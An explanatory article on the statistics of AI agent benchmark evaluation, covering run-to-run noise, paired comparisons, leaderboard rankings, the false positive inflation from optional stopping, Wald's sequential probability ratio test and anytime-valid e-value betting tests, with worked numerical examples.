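# Statistical testing of AI agent benchmark results under sequential sampling and dependent runs

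## What does an agent's benchmark score measure?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands and browsing web pages, step after step until it finishes or gives up. An agent benchmark is a set of problems, such as bugs in a real code base, each with a check that determines whether the agent solved it. Developers, customers and governments use the resulting scores to choose between agents and to judge what a new one can do.

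Benchmark scores are noisy because an agent may solve a problem today and fail it tomorrow with nothing changed, and because another equally reasonable set of problems would have produced a different score. A statistical test is a rule for deciding whether the difference between two scores is larger than this noise would readily produce. Textbook tests assume that the evaluator fixed the amount of data in advance and that the observations are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful in agent evaluations. Runs are expensive, so evaluators watch the results arrive and would like to stop once the answer is clear, which statisticians call sequential sampling. Evaluators also often run an agent several times on the same problem, and results from the same problem tend to resemble each other.

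### Tasks, runs and scores

A *task* is one concrete problem with its own starting state and scoring rule. For example, an agent might be given a copy of a code repository with a known bug and scored by a set of tests that the repaired code must pass. A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial". NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses the same term in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and calls a task a "test item". An agent's harness, or scaffold, is the program that passes inputs to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The same model in another harness is a different agent because, as Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together.

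Here are the results of an invented agent, A, on five tasks with three runs each, where 1 means success and 0 means failure.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a date-parsing bug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rename a database column | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Add a login timeout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Speed up a slow query | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Repair a broken build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

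The agent's score is the mean of the five success rates, 11/15 or about 0.73. Most published scores come from a thinner table than this one. According to Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, most papers run the agent once per task, so that they have a single column. An evaluator with only the second column would report 0.60, and one with only the first would report 0.80. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, describes a single run as an unbiased but very imprecise estimate: single-run scores average out to the right value over many repetitions, while any one of them may be well off. (On a real benchmark of 500 coding tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues saw the score of an unchanged agent move by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run.)

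Besides the mean, one can use the table to calculate *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all k runs succeed. Agent A has a pass@3 of 0.80, because it solved four of the five tasks at least once, and a pass^3 of 0.60. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same behavior every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found large differences between the measures for one coding agent, which had a mean success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

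### These tasks, or tasks like these

An evaluator who settles on the mean must also choose the *target quantity*, which is the number they want to estimate. Agent A's 0.73 could describe how it does on these five tasks or how it would do on tasks of this kind. With a *fixed benchmark*, the claim is about only the listed tasks, and the target quantity is the average of the five success rates that endless runs would reveal. With a *task population*, the five tasks represent a wider supply, and the target quantity is mean success over that whole supply. The US standards agency NIST calls these two quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

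The best estimate is 0.73 either way, but the standard error differs, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically be from its target if someone repeated the whole evaluation.

Repeating the fixed benchmark would use the same five tasks, so only the outcomes of the runs could change. In the table, only the slow query's results varied between runs. Its three results have a variance of 1/3 and the other tasks have none, so the average variance over the five tasks is 1/15. Dividing this by the 15 runs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.067.

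If the score is meant to estimate performance on the task population, repeating the experiment would mean drawing five new tasks, so the standard error must also include the variation in success rates between tasks. The five rates in the last column have a variance of 0.189. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.194, almost three times the value for the same five tasks, though both are calculated from the same fifteen results.

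A common shortcut treats the fifteen results as independent observations and computes a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27 / 15), or 0.114. This standard error is too large for the fixed benchmark and too small for the task population. The error is of a similar size in practice. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that, in repeated-run code evaluation, the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. Ye also describes an extreme case in which an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Every repetition on those tasks scores exactly 0.5, but the shortcut still gives a nonzero error margin.

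(The standard errors for agent A are themselves rough. Three successes in three runs are quite compatible with a task that the agent fails one time in ten. Five tasks are also far too few for the usual recipe of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors.)

Statisticians disagree about which target should be the default. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population", because researchers usually want to measure the underlying skill. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, takes the same view of most evaluations but allows exceptions, such as a driving-theory test with published questions, where only the listed questions matter. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that curated benchmarks often include adversarial and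 edge cases and need not represent any wider population, so they estimate accuracy on the benchmark's own questions.

That objection seems hard to dismiss for agents. Nobody picks coding tasks at random from a list of all existing bugs, so a claim about a task population always depends on an argument about how the benchmark's makers collected their tasks. A claim about a fixed benchmark needs no such argument, but it gives a buyer little information about how an agent will perform on next month's work. An evaluator can legitimately report either claim, but the small error margin computed for the fixed benchmark does not support the broader one. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

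### Why more runs help only so far

Two sources of variation are at work in the table. Tasks differ in difficulty, and runs of one task differ by chance. Miller adds them up in a formula for the task population. With n tasks and K runs per task,

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n.

Averaging over K runs reduces only the variance between runs. More runs on the broken build can establish very precisely that agent A does not repair it, but they add no information about builds, queries and timeouts that are not on the list.

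For agent A, the variance between runs is 1/15, or 0.067. The variance between tasks is 0.167, which is the 0.189 from above minus the part due to random variation between runs. Differences between tasks make up 71% of the total variance, a share known as the intraclass correlation. If these estimates were exact, the standard errors would shrink as follows.

| Runs per task | Standard error, fixed benchmark | Standard error, task population |
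|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.186 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.183 |

With more runs per task, the error approaches zero for the fixed benchmark but only 0.183 for the task population. Going from 3 runs per task to 100 therefore barely reduces the population error. Using the original fifteen runs on fifteen different tasks, one run each, would have reduced it to 0.125.

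Adding tasks can only partly reduce the uncertainty in a claim that extends beyond one benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves that the variation due to the choice of benchmark and scaffold remains no matter how many tasks the evaluator adds.

### Comparing two agents

A single score is rarely enough, because the question is usually whether a new agent beats an old one. Suppose an older agent, B, attempts each of the same five tasks three times and has success rates of 1.00, 1.00, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.00. Its mean is 0.60, which is 0.13 below agent A's.

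The *paired difference* is one agent's score minus the other's on the same task. Here the five paired differences are 0, 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0. Their mean is again 0.13, with a standard error of 0.082 for the task population. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and combined the two agents' separate standard errors would get 0.275. Pairing reduces the standard error here because task difficulty mostly cancels out. For example, a build that neither agent can repair lowers both scores but doesn't change the difference. Wang compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same gap is better evidence of a difference in ability when both students take the same exam.

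Pairing also makes extra runs more useful. Differences between tasks can easily dominate the uncertainty in a single score. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, reports that the small set of questions contributed more to the uncertainty of a model's standing against humans than run-to-run variation did. Pairing cancels differences in task difficulty, and Wang found, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, that noise between runs typically exceeds noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons. Repeating runs can therefore make these comparisons considerably more precise.

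Is A's lead real? The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a test tries to refute, here that A is no better than B on any task. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as favorable to A as the one at hand. A simple way to get one is to count directions. The agents differ on two tasks, and both differences favor A. If the agents were equally good at every task, each difference would be as likely to point one way as the other, and both would favor A with probability 1/4. The p-value is therefore 0.25. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a common misreading.)

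Evaluators conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most 0.05, so a p-value of 0.25 is far too high to reject it. This threshold keeps the *false positive rate*, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, at or below 5%.

This result does not show that the agents are equal. *Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a real difference of a stated size exists, and this test has very little. Even if the agents differed on four tasks and A won all four, the p-value would be 1/16, which is still above 0.05. A would have to win all five tasks to bring it down to 1/32, which is impossible because neither agent repairs one of the builds.

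Real benchmarks are larger, but often still not large enough. In one of Miller's examples, it takes about 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%. This assumes no run-to-run noise and two models that agree moderately on which questions are hard. In another example, with 198 questions and realistic noise between runs, increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

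With one run per agent and task, the mean paired difference equals the share of gains (tasks that only the new agent solved) minus the share of regressions (tasks that only the old one solved). Zhang shows that a regression does not necessarily mean the new agent is worse at that task. If both agents succeed half the time on every task and their runs are independent, a quarter of the tasks will show a regression even though the new agent is no worse at any of them.

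### What leaderboard ranks leave unstated

Public leaderboards mostly report a score and a rank. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) examined the released records of five leaderboards to see when the data support the claim that one agent is better than another. The answer depends on the quantity being compared, which published rankings often do not state.

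Two top entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories, have success rates of 0.792 and 0.788, or 396 and 394 problems solved. The first entry did better on those 500 problems, but ranking the two by coding ability requires specifying the population of problems the score should represent. Huang tried one in which every repository counts equally. An entry with a raw score of 0.788 then ranked first at 0.780, and one of the two entries tied at 0.792 dropped to 0.768. The intervals around both reweighted scores run from about 0.69 to 0.83 or higher, so the new order is no more certain than the original.

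The top ten entries form 45 pairs. Huang called a pair resolved only if the 95% interval for the reweighted difference excluded zero and the difference was at least 2 percentage points. Five pairs were resolved with a stable order, one more was sensitive to the choice of target, and the remaining 39 were "underpowered". With an interval wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons at once, no pairs were resolved.

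The figure of 39 may partly reflect the 2-point rule and the equal weighting of repositories. A pair with a true gap of one point would fail the rule no matter how much data was collected. Equal weighting also makes the estimates noisier, because a few problems from a small repository then count for a lot. The interval around the equal-weight score of 0.768 extends about 7 points either way, compared with about 3.6 points for the plain average of 0.792 over 500 problems. Some of these pairs might therefore separate under the plain average, though a pair only two problems apart would not. Not every leaderboard is this crowded at the top. All 66 comparisons among the top twelve entries of the Open Agent leaderboard were stable, although its records are too coarse for a task-by-task analysis.

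Besides the population of tasks, a rank can leave the judge, the scoring rule and the run settings unspecified, and each can affect the results. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs, human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an AI judge ranked GPT-4o first. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, counting an agent as successful if any of four attempts worked raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. On the same benchmark's telecom tasks, o4-mini's score ranged from 0.421 to 0.989 across four published run settings that Huang examined.

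## Why does stopping when the result looks good mislead?

A benchmark result can also depend on when the evaluator stopped collecting data. *Optional stopping* means using the results so far to decide when to stop. For example, an evaluator might compare two agents batch by batch, test the difference after each batch, and stop as soon as the new agent's lead is significant. An ordinary 5% test has a false positive rate of 5% only if the evaluator runs it once, on a sample whose size did not depend on the results.

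### How repeated looks add up

Suppose that two agents are equally good at every task, so a task on which their results differ favors the new agent with probability 1/2. The evaluator counts how many of these tasks favor each agent, as in the comparison of agents A and B. They test the counts after 5, 8 and 11 such tasks and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the p-value is at most 0.05.

| Look after | Wins needed | False positive rate of this look alone | First rejected at this look | Running total |
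|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 tasks | 7 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 11 tasks | 9 | 3.3% | 1.2% | 6.3% |

Each look on its own has a false positive rate below 5%, but the three together produce a false positive 6.3% of the time. This happens because the evaluator collects more data when the new agent isn't clearly ahead, which gives it another chance, but stops when it is, before a lucky lead can fade. For example, if the new agent would win the first five tasks and lose the next three, the evaluator stops after five and never sees the losses. Five wins out of eight would have given a p-value of 0.36. Of all the false positives under this rule, 48% would no longer have been significant after 11 tasks.

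The total is lower than 9.9%, the sum of the three separate rates, because the looks share data. *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* points out that the p-value after 25 measurements rests largely on the same 24 measurements as the previous p-value. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. With ten equally spaced looks at one growing dataset, each using a two-sided 5% test, this happens about 19% of the time, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*.

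| Number of looks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The false positive rate keeps rising as the evaluator checks the results more often. By the time a dataset has grown tenfold, nine tenths of it is new, so the evaluator has an almost independent chance of finding a significant difference by luck. Going from 10 looks to 100 adds 18 percentage points to the rate, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 16. An evaluator who keeps testing will therefore always find a significant difference eventually, even if there is no true difference, though it may not last. In one simulation with no true effect, the p-value first fell below 0.05 at 42 measurements and was back above it at 43. It crossed 0.05 several more times and was far from significant by 150.

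Optional stopping also exaggerates the size of the difference. Among the false positives in the coin-flip example, the new agent appears to win an average of 93% of the tasks on which the two agents' results differ, when its true win rate on those tasks is 50%.

### False positive rates in simulated evaluations

Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated a rolling leaderboard of poker-playing agents. They took the results of 71,439 hands, already corrected to remove much of the luck, and shifted the results of each of the 15 agent configurations to average zero, so any effect found in these data is false. Each of 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries drew 5,000 hands from the pool. After every hand from the 30th onward, a monitor computed an ordinary 95% interval and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero.

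The monitor claimed an effect for 1,227 of the 2,000 entries, or 61%. Half of these claims came within 59 hands, so repeated looking may not be the only cause. An ordinary interval based on a few dozen poker hands can be too narrow, because rare large pots strongly affect the result. When Li and colleagues added a small real effect, 0.05 of poker's basic compulsory bet per hand, the monitor claimed an effect for 86.6% of entries. A claim was only about 1.4 times as likely with this effect as with none, so a claim from such a monitor is weak evidence of a real effect.

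*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) studies a decision closer to everyday agent evaluation, whether a registry should admit an agent skill. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can read while it works. A registry can test one by running the agent with and without it on the same tasks and analyzing the paired differences. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated this test on useless skills 20,000 times in each of several settings and counted how often each rule admitted the skill.

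| Rule | Useless skills admitted |
|---|---|
| One t-test after 137 tasks | 4.9% in the default setting |
| t-test after every task from the tenth onward | 20.0% to 34.5% |
| 95% interval checked every ten tasks | 9.7% to 19.9% |

The low end of both ranges comes from a slightly harmful skill, which the rules are less likely to admit by mistake. In the default setting, the two repeated rules admitted 32.0% and 18.1% of useless skills. The rates were similar, at 30.3% and 15.4%, when Chettupalli and Dingari replaced the simulated scores with real differences from a coding benchmark and gave them random signs.

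The interval rule has a lower rate partly because its threshold is stricter. With a single look, a 95% interval lies entirely above zero by chance only 2.5% of the time, so the rule's rate of 18.1% is about seven times as high.

Stopping early is much less misleading when the reason for stopping has little to do with which agent is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the interval around a score is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. In nine trials, each with about 2,000 planned attempts at benchmark questions, the method skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

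Even this rule depends somewhat on the results, because intervals for pass/fail scores narrow faster near 0% and 100%. If a model starts with a long string of failures, testing could stop just before a rare success. Pilditch's software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated score is below 1%. The method also requires the questions to come in random order and the results within each group to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It estimates a score but does not set a false positive rate for the claim that one agent beats another.

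### Looks planned in advance

Medical researchers faced the same problem because they also want to end a trial once the answer is clear. Their standard remedy is a *group-sequential design*, in which they decide in advance how often to look and make each look strict enough that all of them together have a false positive rate of 5%. If Z_k is the observed difference at look k divided by its standard error, the design needs thresholds u_1 to u_K such that, when there is no true difference,

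P(Z_k ≥ u_k at one or more of the K looks) = 0.05.

In the coin-flip example, an evaluator could get close to this by skipping the first look. If the evaluator plans to look only after 8 and 11 tasks, and requires the same numbers of wins as before, the combined false positive rate is 4.9%.

Many sets of thresholds satisfy the equation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two best known. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look. With ten looks, each one requires a p-value of about 0.0107 instead of 0.05. The statistician Klim McPherson published this figure in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. O'Brien and Fleming's design starts with a high threshold and lowers it in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data.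 With ten equally spaced looks, the first threshold is √10, or about 3.2, times the last.

The choice depends on what the evaluator expects. Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early when one agent is far better, but a p-value of 0.03 at the tenth look doesn't count as significant. O'Brien and Fleming's design allows an early stop only when one agent has an overwhelming lead, but its significance threshold at the last look is almost the same as an ordinary test's.

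For either design, the evaluator must fix the number of looks, their timing and the thresholds before seeing any results, which also sets the maximum amount of data they may need. An evaluator who plans five looks and adds a sixth because the fifth was close is using optional stopping again.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in manufacturing, lets the evaluator look at the results after every observation, without planning the number of looks in advance. The evaluator must, however, name two specific success rates to choose between. The test tracks the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results so far under one rate divided by their probability under the other.

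Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses the SPRT to check whether a change to an agent has made it worse. In the paper's worked example, the agent should succeed in 90% of runs, and the test should catch a drop of 10 percentage points, to 80%. After s successes and f failures, the likelihood ratio is

LR = (0.80 / 0.90)^s × (0.20 / 0.10)^f.

Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.89 and each failure doubles it, so a high ratio is evidence that the agent has got worse. The two boundaries are calculated from the error rates the evaluator will accept. Here α = 0.05 is the probability of failing an agent that still succeeds 90% of the time, and β = 0.10 is the probability of passing one that has dropped to 80%.

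- If LR reaches (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18, the agent fails.
- If LR falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105, the agent passes.
- Between the two, the evaluator carries out another run.

An agent passes the test if its first 20 runs all succeed and fails it if its first five all fail. Most cases are less clear. Ten successes and two failures give a ratio of 1.23, close to the starting value of 1, so the evaluator still has almost no evidence about which rate is right.

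Why is it safe to look after every run here? If the true rate is 90%, the next run multiplies the ratio by 0.80/0.90 nine times out of ten and by 2 one time out of ten. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. The ratio therefore has an expected value of 1 however many runs the evaluator carries out, and no stopping rule can push that average above 1. If more than one evaluation in 18 reached a ratio of 18, those evaluations alone would bring the average above 1. The false positive rate thus cannot exceed 1/18, or 5.6%. This is slightly above the intended 5% because Wald's boundaries are approximations, but the actual rate is usually lower, since a failure doubles the ratio and tends to carry it well past 18. (The e-values of the next section build on the same argument.)

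Bhardwaj reports that the example would take 109 runs with a fixed sample, and an average of 52 with the SPRT if the agent is fine or 34 if it has got worse. The paper's own formulas instead give about 190, 54 and 54. The 190 is too high for a fair comparison because its formula allows for noise in a second group of runs and for differences in both directions. A one-sided test of a single agent against a stated rate needs about 100 runs, so the SPRT saves roughly half of them.

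Bhardwaj measured larger savings. Across ten combinations of models and scenarios, such as customer support and code generation, the SPRT stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, a saving of 78%. However, the agents succeeded in every run. An agent passes the test fastest when it never fails, which also explains why the number of runs barely varied. The experiment therefore shows the saving for flawless agents, but not how quickly the test detects a real decline.

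The SPRT is slowest when the true success rate lies between the two rates it compares. At about 85.5%, the evidence from successes and failures tends to cancel out, and the average number of runs rises to around 80 by Wald's approximation. The test has no maximum number of runs, so an evaluator whose budget runs out before the result reaches either boundary has no verdict.

A version of the test can also compare two agents using only the tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, this version admitted 4.3% of useless skills in the default setting, compared with 32.0% for the repeated t-test. This version works only for pass/fail scores with one run per agent and task, and the evaluator must state in advance how large an advantage they are looking for.

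An evaluator using any sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) must fix both success rates and both error rates before seeing any results. Choosing the tolerated drop in success rate after seeing the first results would let those results influence the test, much as an unplanned look does.

The guarantee also depends on how the runs relate to each other, because the average multiplier is 1 only if the next run succeeds with probability 0.9 regardless of earlier results. Bhardwaj assumes this by treating runs as independent draws with a constant success rate, but notes that the assumption can fail, for example if a provider returns stored answers to repeated inputs or updates the model during a test. Bhardwaj recommends varying the random seeds, shuffling the order of runs and keeping tests short, but leaves a version of the test for dependent runs to future work.

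## How do e-values allow stopping at any time?

Wald's likelihood ratio is safe to check after every run because its expected value stays at 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Many other statistics share this property. An *e-value* is a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, because a quantity that can't go below zero and averages at most 1 is rarely large. (P-values work the other way round, since small ones count as evidence.)

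*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) explains the definition as a bet. A skeptic pays one dollar for a contract whose payout depends on results nobody has seen yet. Someone who believes the null hypothesis will sell this contract if they expect to pay out no more than a dollar on average. The payout is the e-value. If it is $20, either the skeptic was lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

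### Betting on one task after another

Suppose that a customer wants an agent only if it solves more than half of all tasks of some kind. The evaluator gives the agent one run at each of a series of new tasks and records X = 1 for a success and X = 0 for a failure. The null hypothesis is that the mean of X is m = 0.5. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, after each result, multiplies it by

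1 + λ(X − m).

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the evaluator must choose before seeing X. With λ = 0.5, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.25 and a failure by 0.75. If the agent succeeds half the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. If it succeeds less often, the expected wealth shrinks, so the bet also tests the broader claim that the agent solves at most half of the tasks.

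Fourteen successes in a row bring the wealth to 1.25^14 = 22.7, which is above 20, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. Thirteen bring it to only 18.2. Each failure increases the number of successes needed to reach the threshold.

| Failures so far | Successes needed to reach 20 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 100% |
| 2 | 17 | 89% |
| 5 | 20 | 80% |
| 10 | 27 | 73% |
| 20 | 40 | 67% |

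An ordinary test planned for exactly five tasks would reject the null hypothesis after five successes, so the freedom to stop at any time has a price. In return, the evaluator's plans for stopping no longer matter. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a dataset with seven successes and one failure. The p-value is 0.035 if the experimenter planned to collect eight results, but 0.078 if they planned to stop after five successes in a row. Someone who receives the data without the plan can't tell which is right. The wealth is 3.6 in both cases. (E-values give no protection against an experimenter who leaves out early failures or reports only the best of several batches.)

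The formula works for any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit. An evaluator can also use it to compare two agents. Let D be the new agent's score minus the old agent's score on the same task. D lies between −1 and 1, so the evaluator can set X = (1 + D)/2 and test m = 0.5, the claim that the new agent is no better on average. With λ = 0.5 and pass/fail scores, a task that only the new agent solves multiplies the wealth by 1.25, a task that only the old one solves multiplies it by 0.75, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

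### Why the threshold is 1/α

The threshold comes from *Ville's inequality*. If the null hypothesis is true and W_t is the wealth after t tasks, then for any false positive rate α,

P(W_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

The proof extends the argument for the SPRT. Stopping as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α has the same effect as setting λ = 0 for every later task. A bet of zero is also fair, so the expected wealth after n tasks is still at most 1. The wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α if the evaluator has stopped, so the probability of having stopped by task n is at most α. This is true for every n, so it is also true when the number of tasks is unlimited.

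The threshold is 20 for α = 0.05 and 100 for α = 0.01. The bound is fairly tight in the example. A single success can't raise the wealth from below 20 to more than 25, and if the wealth never reaches 20, it eventually falls almost to zero. Since the average wealth must still be 1, the false positive rate with unlimited tasks is between 4% and 5%.

The proof depends on wealth never becoming negative. A casino gambler who doubles the stake after every loss needs unlimited credit to be certain of coming out ahead. An evaluator can't borrow, so λ must lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m, or between −2 and 2 in the example. Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939 and, according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. A gambler who starts with one unit and tries to bankrupt the casino will probably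 fail.

The running wealth is an *e-process*, so it is an e-value whenever the evaluator stops. A test based on it is *anytime-valid*, because its error guarantee holds under every stopping rule, even one that nobody specified in advance. The evaluator can stop when the budget runs out or a deadline arrives, and can resume later. If one team stops with a wealth of 8, another team can decide that the result looks promising and continue from 8 with new tasks, and it then needs to multiply the wealth by only 2.5 to reach 20. Ordinary p-values are hard to combine in this way, because the decision to run the second study depended on the result of the first.

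If wealth reaches 20 and later falls, the evaluator may still reject the null hypothesis, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 if the null is true. However, the e-value at that later point is the lower wealth. An evaluator who prefers a p-value can report 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, which is also valid at any time.

### The SPRT as a fixed bet

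For pass/fail results, choosing λ amounts to naming an alternative success rate,

q = m + λm(1 − m).

In the example, q is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The multipliers 1.25 and 0.75 are 0.625/0.5 and 0.375/0.5, so the wealth equals the likelihood ratio of a 62.5% success rate to a 50% one. The earlier test for a drop from 90% to 80% is also a bet, with m = 0.9 and λ = −1.11.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the betting test is equivalent to an SPRT without the lower boundary. An evaluator using an e-process can stop testing when the wealth is low, but low wealth alone does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

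The betting form is more flexible than a likelihood ratio, which requires a full probability model of the scores. The bet only assumes that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and have a stated mean. The evaluator can also change λ from task to task, as long as each value depends only on earlier results.

### What a poor bet costs

A poor choice of λ can waste most of the test's power, but it does not raise the false positive rate above α. Because wealth multiplies, its growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. The best λ for a true success rate q maximizes this average. This λ equals (q − m)/(m(1 − m)), or 4(q − 0.5) in the example. John Kelly popularized this criterion for gambling in 1956.

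Dividing log 20 by the average growth per task gives roughly the number of tasks that the evaluator needs. (The true averages are slightly higher, because wealth usually overshoots 20.)

| True success rate | Tasks with λ = 0.5 | Tasks with λ = 1.2 | Tasks with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | 598 (λ = 0.2) |
| 60% | 159 | wealth shrinks | 149 (λ = 0.4) |
| 70% | 43 | 55 | 36 (λ = 0.8) |
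| 80% | 25 | 16 | 16 (λ = 1.2) |
| 90% | 17 | 9 | 8 (λ = 1.6) |

A small bet makes the wealth grow slowly when the agent is very good. If the agent is only slightly better than the null hypothesis allows, a large bet can fail altogether. With λ = 0.5, the agent needs a success rate above 56.3% for the wealth to grow in the long run. At 55%, the null hypothesis is false, but more tasks usually make the e-value smaller because losses outweigh gains. As a rule of thumb, growth stops once the bet is about twice the size that maximizes growth.

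The largest possible bet, λ = 2, doubles the wealth after a success and reduces it to zero after a failure. The wealth reaches 32 after five straight successes, but after a single failure it stays at zero whatever the later results. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on methods that avoid it.

### Bets for an unknown success rate

Evaluators rarely know the true success rate, so they can divide the starting wealth among several bets and add up what they produce. The total is still an e-value because an average of e-values is an e-value. The evaluator must fix the shares before seeing any data. Here is the wealth that four strategies would produce from two possible sets of results.

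| Strategy | 20 successes in 25 tasks | 120 successes in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 20.6 | 43.1 |
| λ = 1.2 | 124 | almost 0 |
| Half the wealth on each | 72 | 21.5 |
| Wealth spread evenly over every rate from 50% to 100% | 48.5 | 9.7 |

Splitting the wealth between two bets can at worst halve the e-value of the better one. At a true success rate of 80%, it takes about four extra tasks to make up that loss. Spreading the wealth over every possible success rate also protects against a bad guess, but puts much of it on rates far from the true one. After 120 successes in 200 tasks, the e-value from this strategy is still below 20, while the single bet of 0.5 and the two-way split have both passed 20.

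Another solution is to learn λ during the test. Suppose that an agent has solved eight of its first ten tasks. The best bet for an 80% success rate is λ = 1.2, which the evaluator may use on the eleventh task but not retroactively on the first ten. Those ten results give a wealth of 3.4 with λ = 0.5 and would have given 6.9 with λ = 1.2, but the second figure isn't an e-value because λ was chosen using the same results. For an agent that succeeds half the time, choosing the best positive bet in hindsight gives an average wealth of 2.8 after ten tasks, well above the maximum average of 1 allowed for an e-value.

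Learning from very few results can also lead to betting the farm. After one success in one task, the estimated success rate is 100% and the corresponding bet is λ = 2. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, therefore recommend a cap. They set the size of the bet on task t to

λ_t = √(2 log(2/α) / (v × t × log(t + 1))),

where v is the variance of the scores as estimated from earlier tasks, and limit a positive bet to 1/2 or 3/4 of its maximum, 1/m. For α = 0.05, m = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds about half the time, the lower cap holds the bet at 1 for roughly the first ten tasks. By the hundredth task it has shrunk to about 0.25.

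Ramdas and Wang compared several strategies for testing whether a mean was zero, using simulated, normally distributed data with a true mean of 0.3. Wealth grew clearly more slowly with a fixed bet designed for a mean of 0.1 than with one designed for 0.3. By their formula, the average logarithm of wealth grows by 0.025 per observation instead of 0.045, so wealth takes about 120 observations to reach 20 instead of 67. Over 500 observations, the learned and divided bets came much closer to the ideal bet, without the evaluator needing to know the true mean.

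### From a test to a confidence sequence

A customer may want to know the agent's success rate as well as whether it exceeds 50%. The evaluator can estimate it by testing every candidate rate from 0 to 1 on the same data. Each candidate has its own imaginary wealth, which starts at 1, and the evaluator discards the candidate once that wealth reaches 20. The range of remaining candidates is updated after every task, which produces a series of intervals called a *confidence sequence*. With a threshold of 20, the probability that every interval in the series contains the true success rate is at least 95%.

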